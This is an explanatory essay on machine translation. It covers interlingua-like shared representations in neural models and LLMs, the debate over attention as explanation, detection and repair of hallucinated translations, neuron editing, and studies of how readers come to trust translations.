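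In 2009, Way thought that syntax-based systems were only just arriving, and that the field could have had them ten years earlier if it had listened to Brown. Neural networks overtook them within a few years. According to Saphra and colleagues, Google tested promising linguistic methods at full scale, but its statistical system remained a "phrase-based lookup table" to the end. They conclude that the syntactic and semantic work of that period produced no lasting inventions. Researchers had often used linguistic structure to improve systems with little training data, but the improvements did not carry over to systems with a lot. Franz Och, who ran Google's project, had shown in 2005 that quality rose steadily each time the training text doubled.

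Neural systems dropped both the phrase tables and the trees, but they seem to have learned a good deal of syntax anyway. Millière reviews evidence that language models learn hierarchical structure, in which phrases contain other phrases, from text alone. The trees were supposed to supply this structure, and some models learn it from no more text than a child might plausibly hear.

### One network for several languages

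Early evidence for something like an interlingua came from a system that Google built mainly to save effort. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a single network that translates between many languages. A marker at the start of the input specifies the output language. Google trained one such network to translate between English and Portuguese and between English and Spanish, then tested it on translating Portuguese into Spanish, for which it had no training examples. Researchers call this zero-shot translation, and the network scored 24.8 BLEU on it.

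Direct translation worked, but not very well. Translating through English gave better results than relying on whatever representation the languages shared inside the network. Translating into English and then into Spanish, with two ordinary networks, scored 30.9. From Spanish into Japanese, the direct route scored 9.1 and the route through English scored 18.0.

To examine the representation itself, the researchers also took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and had a network translate each version into the other two languages. At every step of a translation, the network computes a list of numbers that summarises the relevant part of the source sentence. The researchers plotted all 9,978 lists as points in three dimensions, and the points clustered by meaning. One cluster, for instance, contained the points from translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere,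 whatever the language.

In a network for Portuguese, English and Spanish, however, many zero-shot translations lay in a large region separate from translations of the same sentences in directions the network had trained on. Translations that lay further away tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.42 between distance and BLEU. This is evidence against a fully shared representation in that network, but it also suggests that sharing is useful where it occurs.

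Other researchers tried to build a shared representation into the network. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) added a layer between the part that processes the source language and the part that produces the translation, which significantly improved zero-shot translation. The designers chose where to put the shared representation and let training determine its contents, so nobody had to decide whether "corner" was one concept or two.

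### Shared features in language models

In 2025, Anthropic asked whether its Claude models contain a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or a common core. Its researchers looked at features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that they can match to concepts, and found some shared by English, French and Chinese. In one experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in each language. According to a review of the full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they could replace the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the features for "small" with those for "hot", or the features for one language with those for another, and the answer changed accordingly. The synonym replacement needed about the same strength in every language. The shared features were mostly in the middle layers, and features specific to one language were often near the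 input and output.

This is better evidence than a plot, because changing the features changed the answer. However, the prompts were very simple, and the model was completing sentences rather than translating them. The layout resembles the analysis, interlingua and generation of the old designs. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a similar three-stage account proposed by several groups, in which a model maps its input to a shared space of concepts, works on the concepts and maps the result to the output language. It also warns that many studies of shared components have not tested whether the components have any effect.

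Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested whether language models translate in this way. Their first test is close to the arithmetic that made interlinguas attractive to designers. There are 306 directions of translation among 18 languages. If a model reads every language into one representation and writes every language from it, then 18 numbers for reading and 18 for writing should be enough to predict the quality of all 306. Brinton and colleagues first tried to predict it from how well the model did in each language separately:

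BLEU from S to T = *a* × (score in S) + *b* × (score in T) + *c*

With scores from a multiple-choice knowledge test, this formula explained 74% of the variation in BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Aya-23-8B. Adding the product of the two languages' scores, to allow for an interaction between them, made almost no difference. Replacing the test scores with each language's average BLEU as a source and as a target raised the figures to 93% and 88%.

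An interlingua could explain these high figures, but a model that internally translated everything through English would produce the same pattern, since quality would depend on how well it translated from S into English and from English into T. BLEU scores also differ between target languages for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, a language with many word endings offers fewer exact matches. Brinton and colleagues found that the target language mattered far more than the source, and they say BLEU may be partly responsible.

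Their second test looked inside the models, at attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They estimated how much each head contributed to a correct translation by replacing its activity with activity from a run on a different source sentence. The heads that mattered most across 56 directions of translation also strongly affected whether the model produced grammatical text in a single language. This rules out a translation mechanism wholly separate from the rest of the model. It is weaker evidence that the heads carry meanings common to all languages, because any translation system, including a rule-based transfer system, needs a part that produces good sentences in the target language.

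In the third test, they trained models further on text in one language and recovered much of the improvement that parallel text would have given. One would expect this if a model only needs to connect a new language to an existing representation. They add that the models may have needed translations in their original training data to form that representation.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) partly addresses whether the representation shared across languages is really English. It reports that models trained on different proportions of English and other languages developed shared representations even when no language dominated.

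Other findings suggest that the sharing has limits. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that an apparently unified space is "deeply fragmented" when the writing system changes. If the representation contained only meaning, it should not change when the same words are spelled in another alphabet. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found more evidence of sharing. Models made to forget facts in one language often partly forgot them in others, and changing the script affected this but did not prevent it. The two results are compatible if a model stores much of its factual knowledge in a form common to all scripts and keeps a good deal of other information separately for each one. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) also summarizes earlier research as showing that languages share representations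 only in part.

### How much it resembles the designers' interlingua

An interlingua in a rule-based system had to contain everything the translation needed, because the generator had no other input. A Transformer can still use information from the source words at every layer while it writes the translation, so it can copy a name or follow the order of a list without using a shared concept. Partial sharing between languages is therefore good enough for a language model.

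The difference also helps with the designers' difficulty in choosing a vocabulary. A network can have a general feature for brothers and specific ones for older and younger brothers, which stay inactive when the text doesn't indicate relative age. Nobody has to decide in advance which distinctions all languages require. But this also means there is no list of the network's concepts to read, so researchers have to identify the features one at a time and may misname them.

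### Were the linguists right about the structure?

A model with some concepts common to all its languages and many features specific to one language resembles transfer systems about as much as it resembles interlingua systems. The linguists who built transfer systems thought that a complete interlingua was impractical. Finding a common representation of smallness doesn't confirm any particular theory either, because translations are supposed to have the same meaning, and a network with limited room can save space by storing that meaning once. Google's smallest network for 12 language pairs had 255 million weights, while separate networks for the same pairs had 3 billion in total.

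More specific claims are a better test, and the evidence for them is mixed. Restricting phrases to grammatical units made translation worse, and linguists' trees had to be altered before they worked well. But language models do learn hierarchical syntax. Brinton and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Brinkmann and others, which found that language models represent grammatical concepts in similar ways across very different languages. Intervening on these representations had predictable effects within one language and in translation. So at least some of the categories in grammar books correspond to something that networks use.

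Researchers who search a network for the categories of grammar risk circularity, because they will tend to find those categories and miss others. The claim that linguists were right would be undermined if the same number of features, chosen without any linguistic theory, predicted and controlled translations better. The claim about a common representation would be undermined if a model translated just as well with the shared features disabled, or if sharing declined as models improved. In Anthropic's comparison, however, the more capable model shared more features between languages than smaller models did.

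The second half of the conclusion, that people should not build the structure themselves, would be wrong if hand-made linguistic descriptions improved a strong system. They did so slightly for Chinese and Urdu in 2008. Today they seem most likely to help with languages that have hardly any text to learn from. Brinton and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models translated a language they had never seen after researchers gave them a grammar book for it. A year later, another group found that most of the benefit came from the book's example translations rather than its explanations of the grammar. That favours learning from data even where data is scarcest, although a linguist had presumably collected the examples.

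## Explaining neural translators

Knowing that a network has a feature for smallness does not help a translator who wants to know why a particular word appeared in a draft. The people who maintained Systran could look this up in a printout. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that each phrase of a phrase-based system's output came from one phrase of the source, so the link between the two could serve as an explanation. Neural translators have no such links. Researchers looked for a substitute first in the weights that a network gives to positions in the source sentence, and later in measures of how much the output depends on the source at all.

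### Attention read as word alignment

Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length and produced the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck. Their network keeps a separate list of numbers *h*ⱼ for each position *j* in the source. Before it writes output word *i*, it calculates a weighted sum of these lists:

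*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ

To get the weights, a small part of the network scores how well each source position matches what the network is about to write. The program then turns the scores *e*ᵢⱼ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

If the three words of a source sentence have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their attention weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. On English–French news, adding attention raised the BLEU score of otherwise similar networks from 17.8 to 26.8.

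It was natural to read the weights as word alignments. Bahdanau and colleagues called the scoring part an "alignment model" and described αᵢⱼ as the probability that output word *i* is a translation of source word *j*. Their plots supported this reading. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the largest weight for *zone* was on "Area", and the largest weight then moved back one English word at a time. For the *l'* of *l'homme*, the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun.

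Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, checked this reading against fast-align, a word-alignment program based on IBM's Model 2. For each output word, they asked whether the source word with the most attention was the one fast-align had linked to it. They also measured how much of the total attention fell on the linked words.

| Direction | Same source word | Attention on linked words |
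|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

Koehn and Knowles print a German–English example in which every weight seems to be off by one position, yet the network translated well. They knew of no intuitive explanation, and they had seen equally large divergences with other training data. Such a shift is possible partly because the network reads the sentence in both directions before it translates, so *h*ⱼ carries information about neighbouring words as well as word *j*.

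Even without such a shift, attention can differ from alignment for good reason. A verb's subject and object can help to choose its translation, so a network may benefit from attending to them when it translates the verb. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) therefore examined whether the differences between attention and alignment were errors. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) lists a paper that, according to its title, found that attention weights in Transformer translators fail at aligning words "but largely explain model predictions". Attention weights could therefore explain a translation well even when they align its words poorly.

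### The dispute over attention as explanation

The main argument about whether attention explains anything took place outside translation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts and answer questions. They left out translation because they thought people seldom stressed interpretability there. But researchers were using attention plots for classifiers just as they did for translation, highlighting the words with the most weight as the ones responsible for the output.

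They reasoned that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They removed one word at a time, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was about 0.3 for movie reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for messages about hockey or baseball. With a different measure of importance, based on gradients, the correlation for movie reviews was 0.37. A simpler network, which did not mix information between positions, reached about 0.65, which suggests that the mixing caused much of the disagreement.

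Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should produce a different decision. In one negative review, which included the words "what a waste of time", the network put most weight on "waste" and scored the review 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and left the score at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

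Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search was too easy. The average movie review in the data had 179 words, so Jain and Wallace had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. They could start afresh for each review, whereas a network has to calculate the weights for every review with the same trained parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

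Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed better tests. First they gave every word the same attention weight. On three of the six classification tasks, the networks did almost as well as before, so changing the weights could not reveal much on those tasks. They also retrained the same network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. Then they trained an entire rival network to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. The rival network did so, but its weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

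Finally, they tested whether the weights helped another classifier, which processed each word without its context and had to use the weights it was given. On movie reviews, where a perfect score would be 1, it scored 0.905 with the original network's attention but only 0.700 with the rival's. It scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.888 when allowed to learn its own. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. The rival's weights did just as well on one of the four tasks, distinguishing two kinds of anaemia, where a few words are usually enough to identify the answer.

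The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation tests convincing, and they confirmed that a network can reach the same verdicts with quite different attention. They thought that whether attention explains a verdict depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be either without the other. The diagnostic classifier showed that attention generally picks out useful words, but not that "waste" decided the verdict on that one review, which is what a reader of the plot wants to know. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the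 weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

The same caution applies to large language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports tests in which a model was told not to use a certain word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use it, the forbidden word received an average attention of 0.011 if the model disobeyed and 0.012 if it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Someone reading the attention plots could not have told the failures from the successes.

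### Translations detached from their source

Koehn and Knowles also described a kind of error that an explanation would be especially useful for. They had several systems translate *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), a line from film subtitles. A neural system trained only on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", a hallucinated translation, which is fluent English unrelated to the source. A statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which readers can at least see is wrong.

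Hallucinations are rare in ordinary use, and earlier researchers had usually provoked them by corrupting the input or the training data. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) looked for ones that occurred naturally. They trained a German–English Transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. They then used existing detection methods to select 3,415 translations, most of them suspicious, for professional translators to annotate. Only 294 were hallucinations, and about 60% were correct.

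Of these, 118 had nothing to do with the source. For a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view, the network produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 kept some connection to the source. For example, a sentence about expensive bus tickets in Stockholm became one about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. The remaining 86 repeated themselves, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

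Several detectors relied on the common belief that a network is ignoring the source words if most of its attention weight falls on the marker at the end of the source sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the translations this test flagged were correct. Another attention test, which counts source words that receive very little weight, did much better, although its designers had meant it to find the same pattern.

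The best detector that needed no reference translation was the average log probability of the words the network had chosen:

(1/*L*) Σₖ log P(*y*ₖ | *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁, *x*)

Here *x* is the source sentence, *y*ₖ is the *k*-th word of the translation and *L* is its length. The network calculates these probabilities anyway, so the detector needs almost no extra computation. But a low average does not show why the error occurred. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether the network had been detached from the source when it produced these sentences, because the translators had judged only the text.

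### Measuring the contribution of the source

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured this detachment directly with a method called ALTI+. In each layer of a Transformer, the numbers that represent a word are a sum of parts that come from different words. ALTI+ estimates how much each part adds to the sum and combines these estimates across the layers. This divides the influence on each output word into shares, some from source words and the rest from words of the translation that the network has already produced.

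The detector adds up the source shares for each output word and averages them over the translation. If the source accounts for 70%, 60% and 50% of three output words, the score is 60%. A low score is a warning, because a network that has written "The staff were very" can continue with "friendly and helpful" while using almost nothing from the German. This method differs from reading attention weights, which are only multipliers. Even a large weight adds little if the numbers it multiplies are close to zero.

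Dale and colleagues compared such internal signals with outside measures, which use a separate network to judge the translation. LaBSE, for instance, turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers and scores how similar the source and the translation are. Another measure, XNLI, estimates whether each sentence logically follows from the other. COMET-QE is a leading quality-estimation program. The group set each detector to catch 90% of the hallucinations in the German–English collection and calculated what share of its alarms were right:

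| Detector | Kind | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | Internal | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | Internal | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | Outside | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| XNLI | Outside | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| COMET-QE | Outside | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Source contribution was excellent at finding fully detached translations, which make up only 3 or 4% of the collection. For hallucinations in general, it was hardly better than picking translations at random, which would be right about 9% of the time. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because the score is an average, so a few invented words in a long translation barely change it. LaBSE was slightly better on the worst cases and about twice as good overall, so someone who only wanted to catch errors in German–English translation had little reason to look inside the network.

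The comparison came out differently for other languages. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues had professional translators annotate output in 18 directions from a multilingual system built by Meta. *OTTAWA* (2024) gives the size of the collection as 2,865 examples. The score this time was the share of translation pairs that a detector ranked in the right order of severity, so 0.5 is chance. The best detectors reached 0.89 for languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish and Chinese, and 0.79 for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Most of the outside measures did much worse on these three languages, and XNLI fell almost to chance. This is probably because their own networks were trained on little text in these languages.

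Log probability was the most stable detector across the directions. A method that looked for abnormal attention patterns had done well on German–English, but here it performed close to chance. The group concluded that findings from a single language pair, including part of their own earlier result, largely do not carry over to others. The internal signals had previously led, but on languages with little text they did worse than BLASER 2.0-QE, an external measure trained on many languages to predict similarity of meaning.

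Examining the network's internal workings was most useful for detecting omissions. Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation to measure how much each source word had contributed to the translation. This measure was the best detector of missing content, as one would expect if a network leaves out the words it hardly uses.

Recent systems tend to combine both kinds of evidence. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) checks Sinhala–English translations with log probability, LaBSE and a detector that flags individual words. On 1,485 sentences, the word detector flagged 51 translations from one system and 433 from another, though nobody had verified that these were hallucinations. OTTAWA uses a separate word aligner to find hallucinations and omissions, so word alignment has returned as a check on networks that translate without it.

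### Hallucinations in large language models

Large language models often fail in another way. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports a study of 100 translation directions in which the models' hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, extra text, and failures to translate. Source contribution seems a poor test for some of these errors, because a model that answers a question instead of translating it still depends heavily on the source.

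The older kind of hallucination persists in languages with little text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English by current language models. Every model commonly hallucinated when translating Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. In many cases, the output for an entire set of medical conversations was hallucinated. Much of it had religious themes, perhaps because scripture makes up a large part of the text available in these languages. Some of it was racist or spread misinformation.

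### Repair without reading the network

Wilks argued in 1992 that people need access to a program's representations to correct it. Users of neural translators have regained a good deal of control without such access.

Even hallucinations were often easy to replace. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that log probability had flagged and generated ten alternatives for each, switching off random parts of the network each time. They then used COMET-QE to choose the best alternative. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell to about a third. They concluded that most hallucinations came from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect. Dale and colleagues removed about as many hallucinations when they chose by source contribution, an internal measure, as when they used COMET-QE. Choosing by LaBSE removed slightly more. An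 internal measure can therefore guide this repair but isn't necessary for it.

Terminology constraints let users control how single words are translated. For example, a manufacturer may have a glossary in which *Schraube* is always "screw" and never "bolt". While a network translates, the program usually keeps several partial translations and extends each with probable next words. It can enforce the glossary by accepting only finished translations that contain "screw". This requires neither changing the network nor knowing how it arrives at its probabilities, but the required word may land in an awkward place or have the wrong ending. Other systems insert the required term into the source sentence and use a network trained to copy it. Users of a language model can put the glossary in the prompt.

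One way of adding a dictionary to a neural translator depends on interpreting the network. Koehn and Knowles mention earlier work that used attention to decide which source word the network was translating, then raised the probability of that word's dictionary translations. In their own German–English network, attention seemed to be off by one position, so this method would often have looked up the wrong word, even though the network itself translated well.

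Users can also retrain a network on corrections. A translation company, for example, can train its network further on drafts that its translators have corrected. Koehn and Knowles describe continued training on text from the right field as a popular method, and their results show why the field matters. A German–English network trained only on legal texts scored 31.1 BLEU on new legal texts and 3.5 on software manuals. A network trained on texts from all fields scored 30.5 and 35.3 respectively. Retraining is the "more data" that Wilks refused to count as repair. It can improve a system a great deal, but the user never learns what was wrong and cannot be sure that the mistake will not return in a slightly different sentence.

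A program can also collect the errors. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which a language model translates large amounts of text and a separate metric, BLASER 2.0-QE, picks out the likely hallucinations. The model is then trained further to avoid them. This method depends on a good metric, but it doesn't require knowing why the model hallucinates.

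Sometimes the useful knowledge is about the language. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five language models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language that the paper treats as a dialect. Annotators typically found hallucinations in 15–17% of the translations made with ordinary prompts, and in around 13% when the prompt included translation cues and constraints specific to Sylheti. The gain was modest, but it came from the kind of information that people once wrote into rule-based systems.

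### Editing single neurons

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, attempted something closer to what Wilks wanted. They tried to find the part of a network responsible for a grammatical property and change it. Their networks translated United Nations documents from English into five languages, and each had 500 neurons in the layer they studied. (A neuron here is one number in the list that the network calculates for each word.)

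Researchers first ranked neurons by how closely they behaved like neurons in separately trained networks, assuming that different networks would learn the same important things. In an English–Spanish network, switching off the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with only two or three points for the 50 lowest-ranked.

To control the tense of a translation, they searched for the neuron whose activity best predicted the tense of the translated verb. They then set it to

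α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is its average activity for the original tense, μ₂ its average for the tense they wanted, and β determines how far to push it and in which direction. For "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the Spanish verb changed from *apoyó* ("supported") through *apoyaba* ("was supporting") to *apoya* ("supports").

Changing this one neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. Changing five neurons for each property succeeded in at most 37% of cases for singular and plural and 21% for gender. Yet gender had motivated the experiment, because Google Translate had rendered the same Turkish pronoun as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. Bau and colleagues suspected that the network spread information about gender over more neurons than information about tense.

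More recent work on language models has changed larger parts with better results. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some attention heads focus on the source words and others on cues such as the name of the target language. It labelled the heads partly from attention plots, but it also showed that deactivating the important ones made translation worse. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied three families of models and 20 translation directions, and found that different heads handle choosing the language and preserving the meaning. By modifying only 1% of the relevant heads, they got a model to translate about as well without an instruction as with one. Disabling the heads for either function selectively disrupted that function.

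Changing a single feature can fix a simpler failure. In examples from *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), a small Google model called Gemma-2-2B-IT replied to the source text, elaborated on it or continued it instead of translating it. Amplifying one feature made it translate. This is a repair in Wilks's sense, because the researchers found a part responsible for an error and changed it. The examples concern whether the model translates at all, which is a much coarser problem than one mistranslated verb.

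These experiments offer better evidence than an attention plot, because a wrong label would probably have led to a failed prediction. Source contribution predicted which translations had nothing to do with their source, and editing neurons changed the output as intended. The attention plot for *zone économique européenne* looks right, but it doesn't show what would happen if the weights were different. The German–English plot looks wrong even though the network translated well.

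Predicting an error is also different from being able to change the output, and neither requires an explanation of how the network works. Log probability can be used to predict hallucinations but doesn't explain them, and a researcher can force a verb into the present tense without knowing how the network normally chooses tenses. Even when changing a neuron's activation has the intended effect, the result may support only part of the label given to that neuron. One of Bau and colleagues' tense neurons, in an English–Arabic network, also responded weakly to "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in *-s* like present-tense verbs. When the group changed the activation of a number neuron in an English–Spanish network too much, "The interested parties" was translated as *Gran útil* ("Great useful"), which was singular, as intended, but had lost the original meaning.

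## What makes people trust a translation

Few people who use a translation program examine its rules or weights. They often can't check the output either, because they can't read the source text, so their trust has to come from something else. By Jacovi and Miller's definition, that trust is warranted only if the program's actual capability causes it.

### Weather forecasts

In 1977 the Canadian government began using a rule-based system called Météo to translate weather forecasts. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1993) cites a report that it translated about five million words a year with 80% success. By the early 1990s it translated 20 million words a year with 97% success. Météo also tried to determine which translations a professional should check, and the 80% was the share of the text that it handled alone, not its accuracy. Noise on the communication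 lines had caused many of the failures, and most of the later improvement came from better lines.

Readers of the French forecasts did not have to check them, and their trust seems to have been warranted. Forecasts use a small vocabulary in a few sentence patterns, so the developers knew nearly everything the system would have to produce. A translator dealt with the text that the system could not handle.

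Météo was probably trustworthy because its subject was so limited, rather than because its developers could read its rules. Taum-Aviation, a rule-based system from the same research group, translated aircraft manuals, which have a far larger vocabulary. Its translations cost about a quarter more than human ones, mainly because revising them cost more than twice as much as revising human translations. Church and Hovy thought that very few other subjects were both as limited as Météo's and of interest to anyone.

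### Translations that readers knew were poor

For everything else, Church and Hovy advised developers to look for uses in which a poor translation is good enough. (Church spoke in the Montreal debate.) They wrote that a good use should attract its intended users and make clear to them what the system can and cannot do.

In a Canadian government trial of a commercial system called Weidner, translating a text from scratch was nearly twice as fast as running it through the system and correcting the output to a professional standard. None of the participants wanted to continue. In one text, the program put a French article before each name in a long list of crop varieties, and somebody had to delete the articles one by one.

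A reader of a machine translation can skip an unnecessary "the" or "a". From 1963 to 1973, two nuclear research centres, at Ispra in Italy and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, gave their staff uncorrected machine translations. Bozena Henisz-Dostert surveyed these readers at the end of the period. They said that 21% of the text was unintelligible and that it took almost twice as long to read as a text written in English. Yet 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87% preferred it to human translation if the human translation took three times as long. The readers knew the program's quirks well. They were fond of "waterfalls", its mistranslation of "cascades", and asked the developers not to correct it.

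The readers' trust in this program was well placed, even though the program was bad. They relied on it to find out what a paper was about and whether it deserved more attention, and they could see where it had failed.

Mitchell objects that this strategy moved work from professional translators to readers, who had to train themselves to interpret bad output. The developers could then call the system a success because they no longer compared it with a professional. Church and Hovy openly acknowledged part of this, writing that the trick was to persuade translators and users "to accept lower quality", and that users were easier to persuade. They also proposed a tool that would print English equivalents under the main words of a French email. Their version was trained on the Canadian parliament's records, so it would have explained *le nom de sa société* ("the name of his company") with "behalf"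 and "society", leaving the reader to work out the rest. They suggested that a user of this tool might eventually become a professional translator.

The survey supports Mitchell on the amount of work, since reading time doubled. But the readers at Ispra and Oak Ridge knew this and still preferred an early translation. The objection is stronger when readers cannot do the work, because they know too little about the subject or because nothing in the translation looks wrong.

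### Fluent errors

In ARPA's tests in the 1990s, Candide's English read better than Systran's but conveyed less of the meaning. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how errors in fluency and meaning affect trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news and asked after each one how much they trusted the system. Participants then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their answer. The first three translations and the last were good. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another and misleading for the third, whose version read well but had a different meaning from the original.

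The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the group that saw another good translation. Participants could see the correct version when they gave their final rating.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. Half of the people who had understood all the other translations misunderstood the clumsy one, so they had good reason to trust the system less. Martindale and Carpuat, who call the experiment a pilot study, showed each group only one example of its error and didn't check whether the misled readers had noticed the discrepancy. Misleading translations were also rare, at about 1% of the output in the 2016 competition from which the examples came, but a single one can cause harm. In 2017 Israeli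 police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which translation errors could lead participants to the wrong place. The participants were 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, who helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. In each of four rounds they read a message from her in Spanish with an English translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant, and learned whether they were right. The second and third translations contained errors. In one message she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, meaning the floor near a lift. The translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes.

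Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error, and misleading translations did not make their choices less accurate. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes in meaning, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. The last two groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Surprisingly, people with no Spanish overlooked even "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", although English speakers had spotted such problems in a preliminary check. There were only 63 of them, however.

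Xiao and colleagues found that these visitors had no method for judging a translation and nothing else to go by, so they followed bad translations even though they were less confident than the Spanish speakers. Someone in this position may rely on a program without trusting it much, and a warning that machines make mistakes will not help unless it comes with advice on what to do.

Afterwards, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after harmless changes in meaning, 2.90 after changes that had led to the wrong picture, and 2.81 after clumsy English. The differences are small, but visitors did trust the translator less when a change in meaning had misled them. Outside a museum, readers often never learn that a translation misled them, so they can't adjust their trust.

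### Helping people decide

Making users trust translations more is easy and can be harmful. Users need to trust good translations and doubt bad ones. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two aids on 65 American physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They did this first without help, then again with one of the aids.

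Thirty physicians saw a quality estimate, which was a program's rating of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English. Translation researchers have long distrusted back-translation because the second step can add new errors or correct those made in the first. Ordinary users still rely on it often.

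The main score combined accuracy with confidence. If *c* is a physician's confidence from 1 to 5 and *S* the number of sentences, the score is

(1/*S*) Σ ± *c*/5

with a plus for each right decision and a minus for each wrong one. Being wrong and certain therefore costs five times as much as being wrong and very doubtful. With quality estimates, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6, where 100 would be perfect. With back-translation it barely moved, from 7.9 to 8.6.

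The results were reversed for dangerous errors. Bilingual physicians had rated the Chinese translation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" as a high clinical risk. Of the physicians who had a back-translation, 91% made the right decision about it, compared with 37% of those who had the quality estimate. For an instruction to take two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. Overly favorable estimates were part of the reason. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, the program had rated two as fully consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning.

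The physicians rated their confidence in using the quality estimates at work at 2.6 out of five, and those who had seen back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6. So the aid that inspired more confidence was worse at preventing serious harm. Back-translation may have prevented more harm simply because it made physicians suspicious, since a physician who rejected every translation would never pass on a dangerous one. It helped them reject bad translations, while quality estimates helped them accept good ones. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two.

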